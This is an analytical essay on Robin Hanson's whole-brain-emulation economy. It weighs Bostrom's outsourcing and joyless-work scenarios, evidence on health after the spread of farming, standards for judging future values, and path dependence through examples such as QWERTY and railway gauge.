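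Pollution does break the condition. In an example from the slides, a tax on polluting goods makes each person pollute less but still leaves too many people polluting, so the government has to tax births as well. If every new emulation added heat to a crowded city and someone else had to pay for the cooling, there would be a similar case for taxing copies.

The condition about families is harder to satisfy. Golosov and colleagues say it is guaranteed if parents are perfectly altruistic towards their descendants, or if families have contracts so complete that parents can in effect dictate what their children do. The slides give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A parent would like a child who spends money sensibly, but knows that this child would spend it on drugs, and so has no child. Both parent and child would have preferred that the child be born and not buy drugs.

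Similarly, Ana might decide against making an hour-long copy because the copy could keep the fee or refuse to end. A contract that bound the copy in advance would remove this obstacle and make the economy more efficient. But Ana seems to have no right to sign such a contract on a copy's behalf.

Neither criterion helps us choose between different kinds of people. Suppose a firm can fill a job with a copy of Ben, who enjoys most of his days, or a copy of Cara, who is usually unhappy but desperately wants to exist. Cara costs a dollar a year less. Switching from Cara to Ben isn't an improvement under either criterion, because the firm's owners lose a dollar a year. Switching from Ben to Cara is an improvement under A-efficiency, because the owners gain and neither worker exists in both cases. P-efficiency allows either choice. A market could meet all the theorem's conditions and still fill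 the world with copies of Cara.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Regardless of the theorem, one argument for trusting competition is its good record. Over billions of years it produced intelligent animals from single cells, and over a few centuries it produced modern living standards from medieval ones. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives two reasons not to expect this record to continue.

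We would see a record of progress even if progress were very unlikely. Imagine that life appears on a million planets and dies out on all but one before intelligent beings evolve. The inhabitants of the remaining planet look back and see unbroken progress from microbes to themselves. They may conclude that evolution tends upwards, even though life died out on every other planet. This argument is strongest for the distant past. It doesn't do much to explain away the fall in child mortality since 1800, because people would still have been around to write history if mortality had stayed high.

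Bostrom's other reason also applies to recent history. Even if competition reliably produced things we value in the past, it did so because they were useful under the conditions of the time. Nobody can copy the best parts of a human brain or connect them to parts of another brain at high speed. Under those limits, a mind that could do a bit of everything and enjoyed company was well suited to survive, but it may not be once the limits are gone.

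### Minds that hire out their thinking

The first of Bostrom's two main scenarios begins with emulations much like Hanson's. Neuroscientists gradually learn to separate a mind into working parts, or modules. Modules that follow a common standard can connect to anyone's mind, so companies rent them out.

An emulation that is bad at arithmetic rents a module to do its accounts. Later it rents others to put its thoughts into better words, and then to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Each time it gets better results for less money. Some emulations still do their own sums for pleasure, as people today grow their own vegetables, but they lose business to the ones who don't. Eventually the most successful competitors are networks of specialised modules that don't resemble a person, and perhaps none of them is conscious. Such a society could be far more intelligent and complex than ours,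 and there might be nobody in it whose welfare mattered.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists our inability to hand over all our thinking among the limits that technology might remove. The essay also refers to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to be copied. They repeatedly moved some of it to a fresh tube, so that the strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 transfers the strands had lost more than four-fifths of their length. They could no longer infect a bacterium, but they didn't need to, because the experimenters supplied what they would have got from one. Bostrom's emulations lose their abilities in a similar way once somebody else sells the results.

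Bostrom allows that minds might not split into separate modules like this. A language module might work well only with the memory and judgement it developed alongside, and the most efficient unit might still be about the size of a human mind. Businesses offer a partial comparison. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding suppliers and negotiating with them costs money, so it is often cheaper to do things in-house. Similarly, an emulation that had to negotiate with outside suppliers for each mental function would get little done. But standard modules would reduce this burden, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to be confident that human-like minds would remain the best design.

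The loss of consciousness is the most speculative step. People who use calculators aren't less conscious, and a rented module might have experiences of its own. But the best argument that emulations would be conscious, Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time, depends on the brain's organisation staying the same. Outsourcing changes that organisation, so someone who is confident that a faithful copy of Ana would be conscious has much less reason to be confident that whatever her copies might turn into would be conscious too.

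### Work without enjoyment

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are conscious but have lost most of what makes life worthwhile. People enjoy humour, music, games, friendship and love because their ancestors who enjoyed such things, or who had the abilities behind them, left more descendants. These tastes may not help anyone compete in a different economy. Perhaps the winners would be minds that did intense, repetitive work without pause, improving some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

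*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, looks more closely at how such workers would feel. Bostrom warns against imagining ourselves in their place, since most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again. How people feel at work now is a little more relevant. But if owners can adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, its mood will depend mainly on what makes it most productive.

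Moderately happy people seem to have done well in the past, so we might hope that the most productive attitude is a cheerful one. But Bostrom suggests that people may have evolved to be cheerful because it showed others that they were healthy and doing well, which made them popular. In that case we are happier than we need to be to get our work done, and an employer who had no use for the display could reduce the happiness. For many jobs, the best attitude might be an anxious determination not to make mistakes. Bostrom presents this only as a possibility that we can't rule out.

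The experiment in which volunteers did about 12% more work after watching a comedy clip is some evidence for the hopeful view. But it compared two ordinary moods in unaltered people, so we can learn little from it about the most productive mood an engineer could produce.

Bostrom also considers whether art and wit might survive because they are hard to fake. A good joke shows that the teller has a quick mind, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow one. But employers could learn the same thing more cheaply by checking a worker's records, and with an emulation they could run a copy for a day. Displays also aren't always worth having. At some potlatches, ceremonial feasts on the Pacific coast of North America, hosts showed their wealth by destroying large amounts of their own property.

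### Could people live on what they own?

Bostrom calls beings whose lives contain the things we value "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for flourishing. They don't have to be the best competitors to survive. If they own capital, they can hire workers more driven than themselves and spend the profits on music and leisure. Retired people already live like this, though most of them would compete poorly with ambitious 25-year-olds. Bostrom doubts that free markets would be enough to protect eudaemonic beings, and there are at least three reasons to share his doubt.

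The most immediate problem is that many people own nothing and have to pay for their other interests out of their wages. Suppose Ana earns $1,100 a year doing accounts and rents the computer she runs on for $1,000 a year. If she spends a tenth of her working time on the piano, her pay drops to $990 and she can't cover the rent. She could spend 9% of her time that way and just cover it. But a rival who is equally good at accounts and doesn't care for music could offer to work for $1,010, and Ana would then have to give up nearly all of her piano time to match the offer.

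Owners have more room to spend, but those who spend less will gradually own more, within families as well as between them. Suppose some members of a rich copy family of music lovers spend 10% of their returns on concerts while others spend 1%. If returns would double a fortune every month without any spending, the thriftier members will be at least three times as rich as the others after two years. Most of the family's wealth will then belong to the members who care least about music. The concertgoers will still be far richer than when they started, so this hurts them only if they need something scarce, such as land or energy, that the others also want.

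The third reason is that property rights have to be enforced, and a government that protects idle owners may have to compete too. Suppose two cities are rivals. One leaves its pianists and their fortunes alone, while the other taxes its pianists heavily and spends the money on factories and weapons. If the second city grows faster, the first may have to copy the policy or risk being unable to defend itself, even if its officials are honest and have nothing against the pianists. Bostrom's remedy is global coordination, which would have serious dangers of its own.

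### An economy that serves no one

In *Book Review*, Alexander illustrates where competition might lead with a story about a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. A mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the profit for something else.

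Then the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with a program that makes business decisions. Each change raises profits. Later, banks that lend in order to grow replace its human shareholders, and operators of trucks that carry raw materials to other factories replace the parents who were its customers. Finally the same changes happen everywhere and there are no people left. The economy still digs mines, builds roads and perhaps sends ships to other planets. Alexander calls this economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

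He considers this the natural end of the economic system, because it now depends on humans only as workers, investors and consumers, and something else could fill each role more efficiently. The emulation economy would be an early stage of this process. Its workers would already have lost their bodies and the ordinary way of having children, and they would lose their leisure next.

The weakest part of the story is the disappearance of the owners. A company can dismiss its workers to raise profits, but it can't normally dismiss its shareholders, and as long as the shareholders are people, they will spend some of the profit on themselves. Owners could still disappear more slowly. Foundations and endowments already hold a good deal of wealth that belongs to no one, and a fund that reinvests all its returns grows faster than one that pays for people's consumption. Such funds could end up with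 nearly all the capital without anyone expropriating the owners. But trustees and courts currently insist that most of these funds serve some human purpose, so the story also depends on that legal requirement being dropped.

An economy like this would be efficient in the ordinary sense, because no change could make anyone in it better off. It would also be A-efficient, since no one would be alive both before and after any change. Only P-efficiency gives a reason to object, because the economy could presumably support some people with good lives, and creating them would make them better off without making anyone worse off. So how we judge the empty economy depends on whether we count the people who might have lived in it.

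Hanson replied to Alexander on Overcoming Bias that competition would mostly preserve evolved habits such as resting, daydreaming and falling in love, because these habits help people work well. He added that many of the people we most admire today are workaholics. He argued that if we can see value in their lives, we should be able to see it in the lives of similar emulations.

That is a good answer to the claim that a hard-working emulation is no better than a machine. It is less effective against Bostrom, who agrees that our habits were useful but asks whether they would stay useful once minds can be divided and recombined. Spiegelman's virus also had useful genes that stopped being useful once it was in a test tube. And if love and curiosity survive because they raise output, they will last only until someone finds a cheaper way to raise it by the same amount. Hanson doesn't deny this,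 since his claim covers only the early part of the era.

### What farming did to farmers

The spread of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, is a case in which one way of life won and we can check how the winners fared. Population growth leaves little doubt that farming won. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, used 5,263 radiocarbon dates from Italy and the nearby islands to estimate how the population changed. The population began to grow quickly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later. Other researchers have estimated from genetic data that populations in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa grew about five times as fast after people took up farming.

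The same people seem to have been getting shorter. In Parkinson's data, average height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago and then recovered. Archaeologists use height as a rough measure of health because children who are ill or badly fed tend to grow into shorter adults. One explanation is that early farmers' bodies put more energy into having children and fighting infection, and less into growth. If so, the changes that made farmers numerous also made them shorter. But people in the region had been getting shorter for thousands of years before farming arrived, so farming can't be the whole cause.

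Height also depends on genes, and many early European farmers descended from migrants. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to allow for this using bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans. They compared each person's height, estimated from the bones, with the height predicted from the DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. The gap then closed over the following ages, and by the Iron Age people were 3.3 cm taller than the early farmers, again relative to prediction.

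This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming. When Marciniak and colleagues also corrected for ancestry, the difference shrank to 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance (P = 0.12).

Later work makes the decline look even smaller. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) measured thigh bones from 659 people and found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than foragers, at least partly for genetic reasons. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. It found that body size stayed fairly stable in China and the Levant, where people domesticated their own plants and animals over a long period while still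 hunting and foraging.

So it is too strong to say that farming ruined people's health everywhere. Early farmers were probably no healthier than foragers, and in some places they were less healthy, yet farming spread regardless. It could do so because it fed more people from the same land, whether or not those people were better off. (Someone who holds the total view might still welcome it, since it led to so many more lives.)

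Farming also made cities, writing and eventually modern medicine possible, and most people alive today are much better off for it. A forager who foresaw farming's first few thousand years and prevented it would have prevented these benefits too. This is the strongest historical reason for patience with a change that starts badly.

But the benefits took a long time to arrive. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe and described a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. Roughly 240 generations lived in that time, and the later gains did not help those who had been worse off. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience 6,000 years in six calendar years, but Hanson expects their era to last only one or two. A recovery as slow as the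 farmers' would be less than half finished when the era ended.

The farmers' descendants could also recover because they still benefited from good food and rest. Evolution changed them a little, but not for the worse. In northern and central Europe a gene that lets adults digest milk became common, and Micó Pérez and colleagues found that ancient people who carried it were noticeably taller. Like the farmers, Hanson's emulations would benefit from becoming richer as long as they kept most of their human psychology, because they could take more time off and enjoy it, whereas a network of unconscious modules would not benefit at all.

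## By whose values should a future unlike ours be judged?

Farming changed people's morals as well as their health. According to Hanson, foragers valued sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety. Farming required people to stay put, work hard and accept their rank, and farmers came to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work. These values didn't come naturally to people with foragers' instincts, so farming societies had to enforce them with strong social pressure.

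Industry weakened that pressure. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that the farming world's threats are less compelling to people who have money of their own, so over the last few centuries we have drifted back towards foragers' attitudes. A farmer's daughter in 1700 who refused the husband her parents chose might lose her only means of support, but a woman with a salary can refuse and still support herself.

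Emulations on near-subsistence wages would lose some of this independence, and Hanson expects them to return to something like farmers' values. They would be more religious, more respectful of rank and less interested in leisure and travel, though their attitudes to sex would stay closer to foragers'. He told Fitch that the theory behind this forecast is "certainly questionable", but plausible enough. One reason for doubt is that an outcast emulation needn't starve, because slow retirement costs so little. But employers could produce a farmer-like population without threatening anyone, just by choosing which people to copy. Hanson thinks the most productive people tend to be religious, conscientious and agreeable, and that big organisations already reward people who don't make trouble.

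### The dreamtime

If Hanson is right, our attitudes are unusual. In the essay *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that people have grown richer only because income has grown faster than population, and that this can't last. Even if income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to produce it with. Unless strong central controls stop them, groups that have many children will eventually outgrow the economy, and most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, as most of our ancestors did.

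Hanson's name for the brief rich period in between is the "dreamtime", after an English term for Aboriginal Australian beliefs about creation. We can live long and happy lives while acting on beliefs and values that would have ruined a poorer society. For example, he says we spend vast sums on medicine that doesn't make us healthier and have far fewer children than we could afford.

Someone who pays for useless medicine wants to be healthy but is mistaken about how to achieve it, whereas a couple who stop at two children know they could have eight and may not be making any mistake. Hanson calls values like the couple's "non-adaptive", meaning that people who hold them will leave fewer descendants than people who don't, but nobody is obliged to want as many descendants as possible.

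Hanson also uses this history to challenge our belief in moral progress, since it suggests that attitudes changed because circumstances did. But wealth can help people notice things that were already true. For example, only a fairly rich society can build telescopes good enough to reveal Jupiter's moons. Similarly, a planter who lived off slaves had a strong motive not to think hard about slavery, and people with other incomes found it easier to see what was wrong with it. And if values lose their authority when circumstances explain them, this applies to the emulations' values as well.

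### A hearing before a verdict

Hanson expects the disapproval to be mutual. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2013), he predicts that when our descendants mention us at all, they will often be pointing out how backward we seem. His book ends by comparing its readers to parents, who may disown a child who opposes their values strongly enough, but should first try hard to see things from the child's point of view. He argues that before rejecting emulations, readers should likewise find out what emulations would enjoy and be proud of, and listen to their criticisms of us.

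Hanson asks for a fair hearing but doesn't claim that it must end in approval. He accepts that people who fight to prevent the emulation era may be true to their core values, even if they would prevent a huge number of lives that the emulations would have been glad to live. To readers who study the era in detail and still want to disown their descendants, he writes in *On Disowning Descendants*, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

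The request is reasonable, but the analogy makes rejection sound crueller than it would be. A disowned son already exists and loses his family, whereas if we decided not to create emulations, no one would exist to suffer such a loss. We are more like a couple deciding whether to have a child, who can decline without wronging anyone.

It also isn't obvious that emulations would be our children. Hanson told Fitch that a farmer two centuries ago could have worried that industry would push his farming children to the margins, or could have sent them to the city to become industrialists. He suggested that we can likewise hope our descendants will become emulations. A reply to Hanson in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* objects that you can call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "descendant" too. The objection is much weaker against emulations, who would remember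 growing up in human families. But the farmer's children could survive the move to the city, while the first scans would destroy the brains they copied.

### Warm and moral people in 2050

We could also ask what people look for when they judge a distant society. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after one of these changes: the world had dealt with climate change, abortion laws were looser, marijuana was legal or, in five of the studies, a religious group had gained power. They rated how this society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology and the like, in how warm, moral and competent people were, and in what people valued. The researchers then checked which of these predictions were associated with support for the change today, such as willingness to vote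 for a Muslim politician.

Participants were more likely to support a change if they thought it would make people warmer and more moral, which the researchers call benevolence. This was the only kind of prediction consistently linked to support after the researchers controlled for the others. According to a passage Hanson quotes in *What About The Future Matters?*, participants were also somewhat more likely to support changes they expected to reduce problems like crime, poverty and disease, but this link disappeared after controlling for benevolence.

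*Choices*, a chapter of Hanson's book, concludes that most people surveyed cared little about future pleasure, wealth, freedom or disease, and mostly about how honest, warm and friendly future people would be. Hanson thinks the emulation world does well by this standard. Most emulations would have lived fifty subjective years or more, and he expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more agreeable. But he also expects emulations to flatter their bosses more and to discriminate against members of less common copy families, so it isn't clear that they would score highly on honesty or kindness to outsiders.

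The study supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than the one Hanson draws. It measured which predictions were associated with support for a policy, but didn't ask people what would make a future good. Support for a policy could also influence the predictions, since someone who already wants legal marijuana will probably predict that it would make people nicer. Hanson was unhappy with the statistics and saw a "slim hope" that better studies would get different results.

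Later studies got somewhat different results, at least for climate change. Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries for *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*. Willingness to act correlated about as strongly with expecting climate action to bring economic and scientific progress as with expecting it to make people more caring and moral.

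Milfont, Bain and colleagues (2014), in *Examining How Projections About the Future of Society...*, put similar questions to two groups of Brazilians. Predictions of greater benevolence correlated only weakly with plans to act (0.18 among 162 students and 0.13 among 180 members of the public), and the second figure could be due to chance. The prediction that people would care more about freedom, excitement and enjoying life had the strongest correlation in both groups (0.32 and 0.22). Hanson expects emulations to care less about leisure and variety than we do, so their world might do badly by that standard.

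Warmth probably still matters a lot to people. *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025) reports that people often expect future societies to be more capable but less close-knit, and that thinking about the future motivates them to do things they believe will strengthen their communities. But warmth seems to be one of several things people want. Bain told Raw Story that other considerations mattered in particular contexts (*Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform*, 2013).

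Even a perfect survey couldn't show whether people are using the right standard. If it found that nearly everyone judged the future only by how warm and moral its people were, Hanson could fairly ask why they objected to a world full of warm and moral emulations, and they might realise that they also cared about other things. A village in 1800 could be full of honest, affectionate people and still lose many of its children to smallpox, and someone who judged it only by its people's character would have had no reason to want a vaccine.

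Hanson's own explanation of the result is another reason not to rely on it. He thinks we tend to view the distant future abstractly, and that abstract thinking serves partly to make a good impression on others. We show that we respect the usual norms by saying that we want future people to be kind. If that is why people give these answers, the answers are better evidence of how people want to look than of which futures are good. Hanson called the finding "pretty sad" and warned that future people might lament our priorities.

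### Defending values you know to be provincial

In *Book Review*, Alexander accepts most of Hanson's history. He agrees that our traditionalist ancestors would have been horrified by our world, and that our values are provincial and arbitrary. But he asks whether he can still defend those values, whatever it takes, because they are his.

We think this way about people all the time, even though it sounds stubborn. A mother knows that if she had married someone else she would have had different children and loved them just as much, but she doesn't conclude that she should be willing to swap the children she has. Someone can value friendship, idleness or family life in the same way without claiming that every possible mind ought to value them.

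But anyone can use this defence. A nobleman in 1780 could have said that rank and deference were provincial values, but they were his, and he would defend them to the death. Alexander's argument explains why he may resist the emulation future, but it gives people who don't already share his values no reason to join him. It also seems to understate the force of some of those values, since our objection to torturing an emulation is more than a report of local custom.

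Alexander also criticises people who approve in advance of whatever values the future will hold. They reason that their ancestors were wrong to be shocked by racial equality and secularism, so they would be wrong to be shocked by their descendants. He recalls a science-fiction story about a fairly ordinary future of starships and aliens, except that rape was legal and people considered it bigoted to object. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander concludes that people who say they approve of any future values are thinking of values slightly more progressive than their own. Hanson's forecast is a better test of their tolerance, because the future it describes moves in a direction many of them dislike.

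In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Alexander is endorsing "the usual forager value of leisure over work". Alexander's preference may well come from foragers, but he had already admitted that his values were provincial, so learning their origin needn't change his mind. A preference for work over leisure also has a history, which on Hanson's account involves a lot of coercion.

### A world with hardly any children

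The standards described so far can lead to different judgments of the same feature of a future, such as the near-absence of childhood. Today about a quarter of all people are under 15. In an emulation economy, a firm could raise one promising child and copy the adult as often as it liked, so Hanson expects children to be rare. They would be like celebrities, because so many later copies would know the details of their lives. If a trillion emulations belonged to 1,000 copy families of equal size, a billion people would remember each childhood.

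No emulation would feel she had missed out on childhood, since she would remember her own. But the world would have very few children, and very few people would raise them.

| Standard | Likely judgement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Present values: what people care about now | A terrible loss | Every earlier era could have rejected its successor in the same way |
| Residents' values: what emulations would care about | Little or no loss | Employers would have chosen people who didn't mind |
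| Shared reflection: what both groups would accept after learning and thinking more | Perhaps a real loss, but a smaller one than we now think | The two groups may never agree |
| Independent truth: what is good whoever believes it | A loss, if children's lives have a value that adults' lives can't replace | We have no agreed way to find out |

By present values, a future without children seems clearly bad. We don't usually think that people who choose not to have children live worse lives for it, but most of us would hate to live in a world with no children at all. A farmer in 1700 might have felt the same about our small families and empty churches. If each generation could forbid any future change that would have appalled it, our ancestors might never have taken up farming, let alone abolished slavery. Our feelings still count, since we have to decide, but we need some reason to think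 we are less mistaken than the farmer was.

### When the residents' approval is circular

Asking the people who would live in an emulation society wouldn't settle whether it is good, because their answers would depend on whom employers had chosen to copy. Suppose that 1,000 people are available to copy. Of these, 900 would miss having children around, enough to do slightly worse work, and the other 100 wouldn't care. Employers copy the 100. A visitor who later asks a million emulations about the lack of children will find that almost all of them are content. If employers had copied the 900 instead, almost all the emulations would have said they missed children. The world would have just as few children either way, so the answers don't show whether a world needs children.

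A numerical example shows how little the visitor learns. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the lack of children is a serious loss and that it isn't. Suppose also that in an unselected population, 80% of people would be content if it wasn't a serious loss and 20% if it was. One contented answer should then raise her probability that it isn't a serious loss from 50% to 80%. But if employers have selected people who don't mind, perhaps 99% would be content if it wasn't a serious loss and 98% if it was. One contented answer then raises the probability only to about 50.3%. Asking a million copies doesn't help much, because they all come from the same selection.

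Adaptive preferences raise a similar doubt about one person's contentment, but here nobody's preferences need to have changed. The 100 may never have wanted children. We have no reason to think their contentment is fake, and it is good evidence that their lives suit them. The argument becomes circular only when someone uses their contentment to show that the world as a whole has lost nothing, or that people in general should want to live that way.

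We can still learn from what the residents say, despite selection. Employers would have little reason to select for a taste in virtual architecture, so if emulations love their cities, the cities are probably beautiful. We should take complaints especially seriously, such as when people whom employers chose for their love of work say that twelve hours a day is too much. Their criticisms of us could also be useful. An emulation might point out that we claim to treasure childhood but let many children spend theirs in poverty, and we could check that for ourselves, whatever led her to notice it. Hanson's advice to listen to the residents therefore works best if we consider their reasons and don't just count their votes.

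### Could we settle it by reflection?

Perhaps the two groups could work out an answer together. Parents could describe what raising a child was like, and emulations could describe life among adults who have known each other for centuries. Some emulations would remember the human era and could compare both ways of life from experience. The two groups might decide that a good world doesn't need a child for every few adults, but should spend something on raising children whom nobody intends to copy for profit.

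They might also fail to agree. If engineers had weakened the emulations' interest in parenting, as Hanson thinks they might, even perfect information wouldn't affect them as it affects us. The answer could then depend on who took part, in which case the employers who chose the emulations would again have influenced it. The fairest participants would be emulations whom nobody had selected or altered for work, but a competitive economy would have few of those.

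Reflection also takes time. *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, an online discussion, distinguishes losing influence over the future from changing values irreversibly, and argues that deciding on an irreversible change now would be "predictably stupid". A shortage of children would be fairly easy to reverse while biological humans still had families, but much harder once nobody alive wanted to be a parent.

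### What if some values are simply true?

Some philosophers think that moral claims, like claims about arithmetic, can be true whatever anyone believes. If it is true that a world without children is worse, the contentment of a trillion emulations doesn't change that. But it is hard to find out which moral claims are true without just consulting the opinions of our own era.

It might help to look for values that people held in very different circumstances. Foragers, farmers and industrial people disagreed about rank, religion, sex and leisure, but in all three eras people raised children and mostly loved them. So an emulation can't dismiss our concern for children as peculiar to the dreamtime. By Hanson's account of history, a world with hardly any children would break with farmers' values as much as with ours.

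But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In every era, people who didn't care about children tended to leave fewer of them, so natural selection favoured people who did. We approve of children partly for the same sort of reason that the emulations would approve of doing without them. So neither their contentment nor our affection for children can show whether a society without children is missing something.

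What children's lives are like is a separate question, and we have better evidence about it. A seven-year-old who runs outside to see the first snow is enjoying herself, and that is good for her whatever her parents or employers have been selected to think. An emulation could check this herself, because she would remember being seven.

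## How far would early events decide the long-run outcome?

Whether emulations miss having children depends on which people employers copy, and that might depend on something as small as who volunteered for the first scan. Early events like this matter most when each success makes the next one more likely.

In a simple model, an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two, so the chance of three reds in a row is 1/4. The urn then holds four red balls and one blue. The next draw is more likely to raise red's share than to lower it, but a fall would be larger, so the expected share stays at 80%. Later draws don't change the expected share either, so red's expected long-run share is also 80%. The chance that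 red ends up with more than half is 15/16. If the urn had started with 500 balls of each colour, three reds in a row would have raised red's share only from 50% to 50.15%.

Suppose copies of two equally good accountants compete for jobs, and each new employer asks one existing employer, picked at random, whom to hire. The first few hires would then have a large effect on which accountant had most of the jobs years later, so having most of the jobs wouldn't show that an accountant was better.

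Economists call this path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes a path-dependent process as one in which long-past events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. In the simple urn, both colours survive and the final split could be anything. But if being common is a bigger advantage, one colour takes over. For example, if the chance of drawing each colour were proportional to the square of its number, then after three reds the next ball would be red 16 times out of 17. David cites a theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and colleagues that one colour's share approaches 100% in such processes, though nobody can tell in advance which colour.

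### When the better competitor starts late

Selection works differently, because one competitor is better. Suppose one kind of emulation gains 10% on its rival in every period but starts with one copy to the rival's 1,000. After *n* periods the ratio is 1.1ⁿ to 1,000, so they draw level after about 73 periods. Early bad luck only delays this. If a fire destroyed half the better kind's computers on the first day, it would need about seven more periods to catch up.

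But the emulation era may not last long enough. If a period is two weeks, 73 periods take 2.8 years, and Hanson expects the era to last only one or two years. After two years, the better kind would make up only about 12% of the total.

| Gain on the rival every two weeks | Time to draw level from 1 to 10 | Time to draw level from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 years | 26.6 years |
| 10% | 11 months | 2.8 years |
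| 50% | 11 weeks | 8 months |

These gains are made up, but they show roughly when luck matters. A kind of worker that is much more productive will take over within months, however few copies it starts with. If two kinds are almost equally productive, the one that starts ahead will probably still be ahead when the era ends, and its members will have the most influence over what comes next.

### Keyboards and railways

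David's main example is the typewriter keyboard. Around 1870, a Milwaukee printer named Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the letters on his machine to stop its type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout, and rivals soon appeared that couldn't jam in the same way. Some had the main row DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was designed for QWERTY from the start. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which led more typists to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too, because it was cheaper to change a keyboard than to retrain a typist.

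David thought this had left us with the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most.

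QWERTY also seems to have worked very well on early typewriters, whose type bars tended to jam when two neighbouring ones moved in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often this would have happened when typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. It would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 14 with an alphabetical keyboard, and once every 27 with Dvorak's. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on merit. That may well be true, but this advantage can't explain why we still use QWERTY on laptops, which have no type bars.

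Railway track width is a clearer case. According to Puffert, George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider track. But new lines have to connect with neighbouring ones, so more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width, including some that carry trains at 300 kilometres an hour.

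In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can persist, but doubt that this often does avoidable harm. Their example is the contest between two video formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good, VHS winning by chance did no harm. If Beta later turned out better in a way nobody could have foreseen, buyers might regret their choice, but it wasn't a mistake when they made it. The market failed only if people could have known about a better outcome and had a practical way to reach it.

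Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argues that a market can get stuck with an inferior technology. In one version of his model, which Puffert sets out, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 19 to someone who joins after 90 others. Technology B is worth only 4 to its first user but 31 after 90 others. The users as a group would do better if they all chose B. But each newcomer compares A with a version of B that nobody uses yet, so everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could sell it below cost until it caught on and profit later. That works only if the owner can foresee that B will improve, and Puffert points out that people usually can't foresee this with new technologies.

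Most of this dispute is about whether markets waste money, but with emulations, path dependence could matter a great deal even if markets don't waste any. Suppose two emulations do equally good work for the same pay: Ben, who enjoys most of his days, and Cara, who is usually unhappy but desperate to exist. By chance Cara gets the first hundred contracts, other firms copy her because they have heard of her, and eventually there are a billion Caras and hardly any Bens. Liebowitz and Margolis would class this with the equally good video formats, because no firm could have made more money by hiring Ben. But the world contains far more unhappiness than it needed to, and no competitor has any reason to correct it.

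### What could tip an emulation economy?

The obvious early event is choosing the first person to scan. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare this to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has been happy for a long time, cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and has little interest in power. Candidates would train for a long time, as the early astronauts did, partly to give them time to back out. Researchers on the project and their relatives couldn't apply, because they might feel pressured to volunteer.

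Feygin and colleagues think so much depends on this person because they assume the first emulation will inevitably become superintelligent. Even without that assumption, the first person scanned could have a lasting advantage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that some improvements to an emulation may work only on the mind researchers tested them on. If engineers running at a thousand times human speed spend a year improving Ana, the accountant, a more talented accountant scanned a year later will have to compete with an Ana who has had a thousand subjective years of improvements.

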